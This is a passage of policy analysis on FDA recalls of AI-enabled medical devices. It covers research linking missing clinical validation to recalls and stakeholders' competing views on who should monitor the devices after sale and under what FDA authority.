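In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that is already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

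Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that large companies sell more devices and so hear about more faults.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

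| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is large, but other features of the devices may explain part of it. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing study information raised the recall rate by 39%, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. The two studies therefore suggest, but do not prove, that weaker evidence before sale leads to more recalls.

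The same data show that the usual sources give little warning. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE. Another seven appeared only in safety notices that makers had issued in Europe, and 22 appeared in neither. The search may have missed reports filed under other names, but FDA can't rely on injury reports alone to reveal faulty devices.

None of these recalls involved a device that FDA classed as generative, and generative devices could do better or worse. In 458 days, the chatbot in the example would be used about 1.5 million times and give 150 harmful answers. But its maker could switch it off in minutes, whereas 108 of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were still unresolved when their study ended. Direct evidence is scarce. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, which includes a literature search up to August 2026, notes that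 reviews consistently identify the lack of assessment after deployment as a critical gap.

The title *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests that FDA already accepts considerable uncertainty about AI devices. For many of them, it has in effect done so without getting stronger monitoring after sale in return.

### Who should do the monitoring?

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics. MedTech Dive reported that FDA received more than 100 comments, and that many of them were about who would have to do the monitoring.

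AdvaMed, the device companies' lobby, argued that existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms for monitoring and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed had made a similar case after FDA's 2024 meeting, when it said FDA should look for gaps in its current framework before seeking new powers. It also thought outside quality assurance laboratories might lack the context to judge a product.

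The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models may carry lower risk and not need postmarket monitoring. This argument is weak when the device is a chatbot, because its users can change even if its model does not, and testing before sale may have missed failures that were there from the start.

Hospitals and doctors wanted more monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that many AI systems are black boxes to their users and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to check them. It also wanted adverse event reports to cover problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. But it agreed with industry that FDA should build on its existing framework and concentrate on riskier devices. It suggested that a detailed monitoring plan could streamline a device's clearance,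 which is close to the trade FDA later raised. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

After the 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology proposed a larger role for hospitals. It asked for validation at each site, comparisons between sites and links to the quality programmes that hospitals already run. The College runs registries that could do some of this work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but radiologists also have long experience with AI. Longhurst similarly told FDA's advisers that hospitals should share responsibility for local testing. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, warned that heavy monitoring duties could limit small hospitals' access to AI tools.

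Patients who commented cared more about what the monitoring would measure and whether they could see the results. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, said that when an AI device goes wrong, patients go through extra visits, tests and distress that standard measures rarely record. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic condition, wrote that for patients approval "is the starting line", and wanted them to know when a model changes.

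The dispute continued in comments on FDA's 2026 paper, which drew more than 500. Several provider groups wanted technology companies held responsible, Vaidya reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for postmarket controls proportionate to risk, and the AMA, the doctors' association that addressed FDA's advisers in 2024, also called for risk-based oversight. Under the paper, device makers are responsible for monitoring, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and payers.

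Monitoring by the maker is a sensible starting point, because the maker can collect and compare conversations from every site, and a chatbot used at home may involve no hospital at all. But hospitals are more likely to know what happened to the patient, so a maker that studies only transcripts will miss some harm. The maker also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for harm, which is an argument for having someone independent check a share of its reviews.

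### What FDA can require, and what it has been willing to accept

FDA has not said whether its current powers cover the ideas in the 2026 paper, though it does have some relevant powers over device makers. Jessica Paulsen of FDA told the advisers in 2024 that the agency might create new device types for generative products through the De Novo route, with monitoring requirements. Her example was authorised sepsis software, whose special controls include a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

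FDA has less power over the others involved. Sonja Fulmer, also of FDA, told the advisers that device manufacturers are the ones within the agency's purview. Requiring hospitals to test devices locally might therefore take a new law or a contract with the manufacturer. Longhurst recommended expanding FDA's authority over AI devices after sale, and the American College of Radiology thought expanded powers might be necessary.

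Even where FDA has the power to accept postmarket data in place of some premarket evidence, it may not want to. Lenz points out that FDA's guidance on benefit and risk already lets postmarket data settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. This claim rests on one firm's experience rather than a count of FDA decisions. The reluctance is understandable, since a company already selling its product has less reason to finish a study that might end those sales.

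Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data. For a generative device, FDA could also cap the number of users until the maker shows what share of harmful answers its monitoring catches. Without that figure, FDA could not tell whether a report of no harmful answers meant that the device was safe or that nobody had found them. The figure matters because, as Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive, the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".
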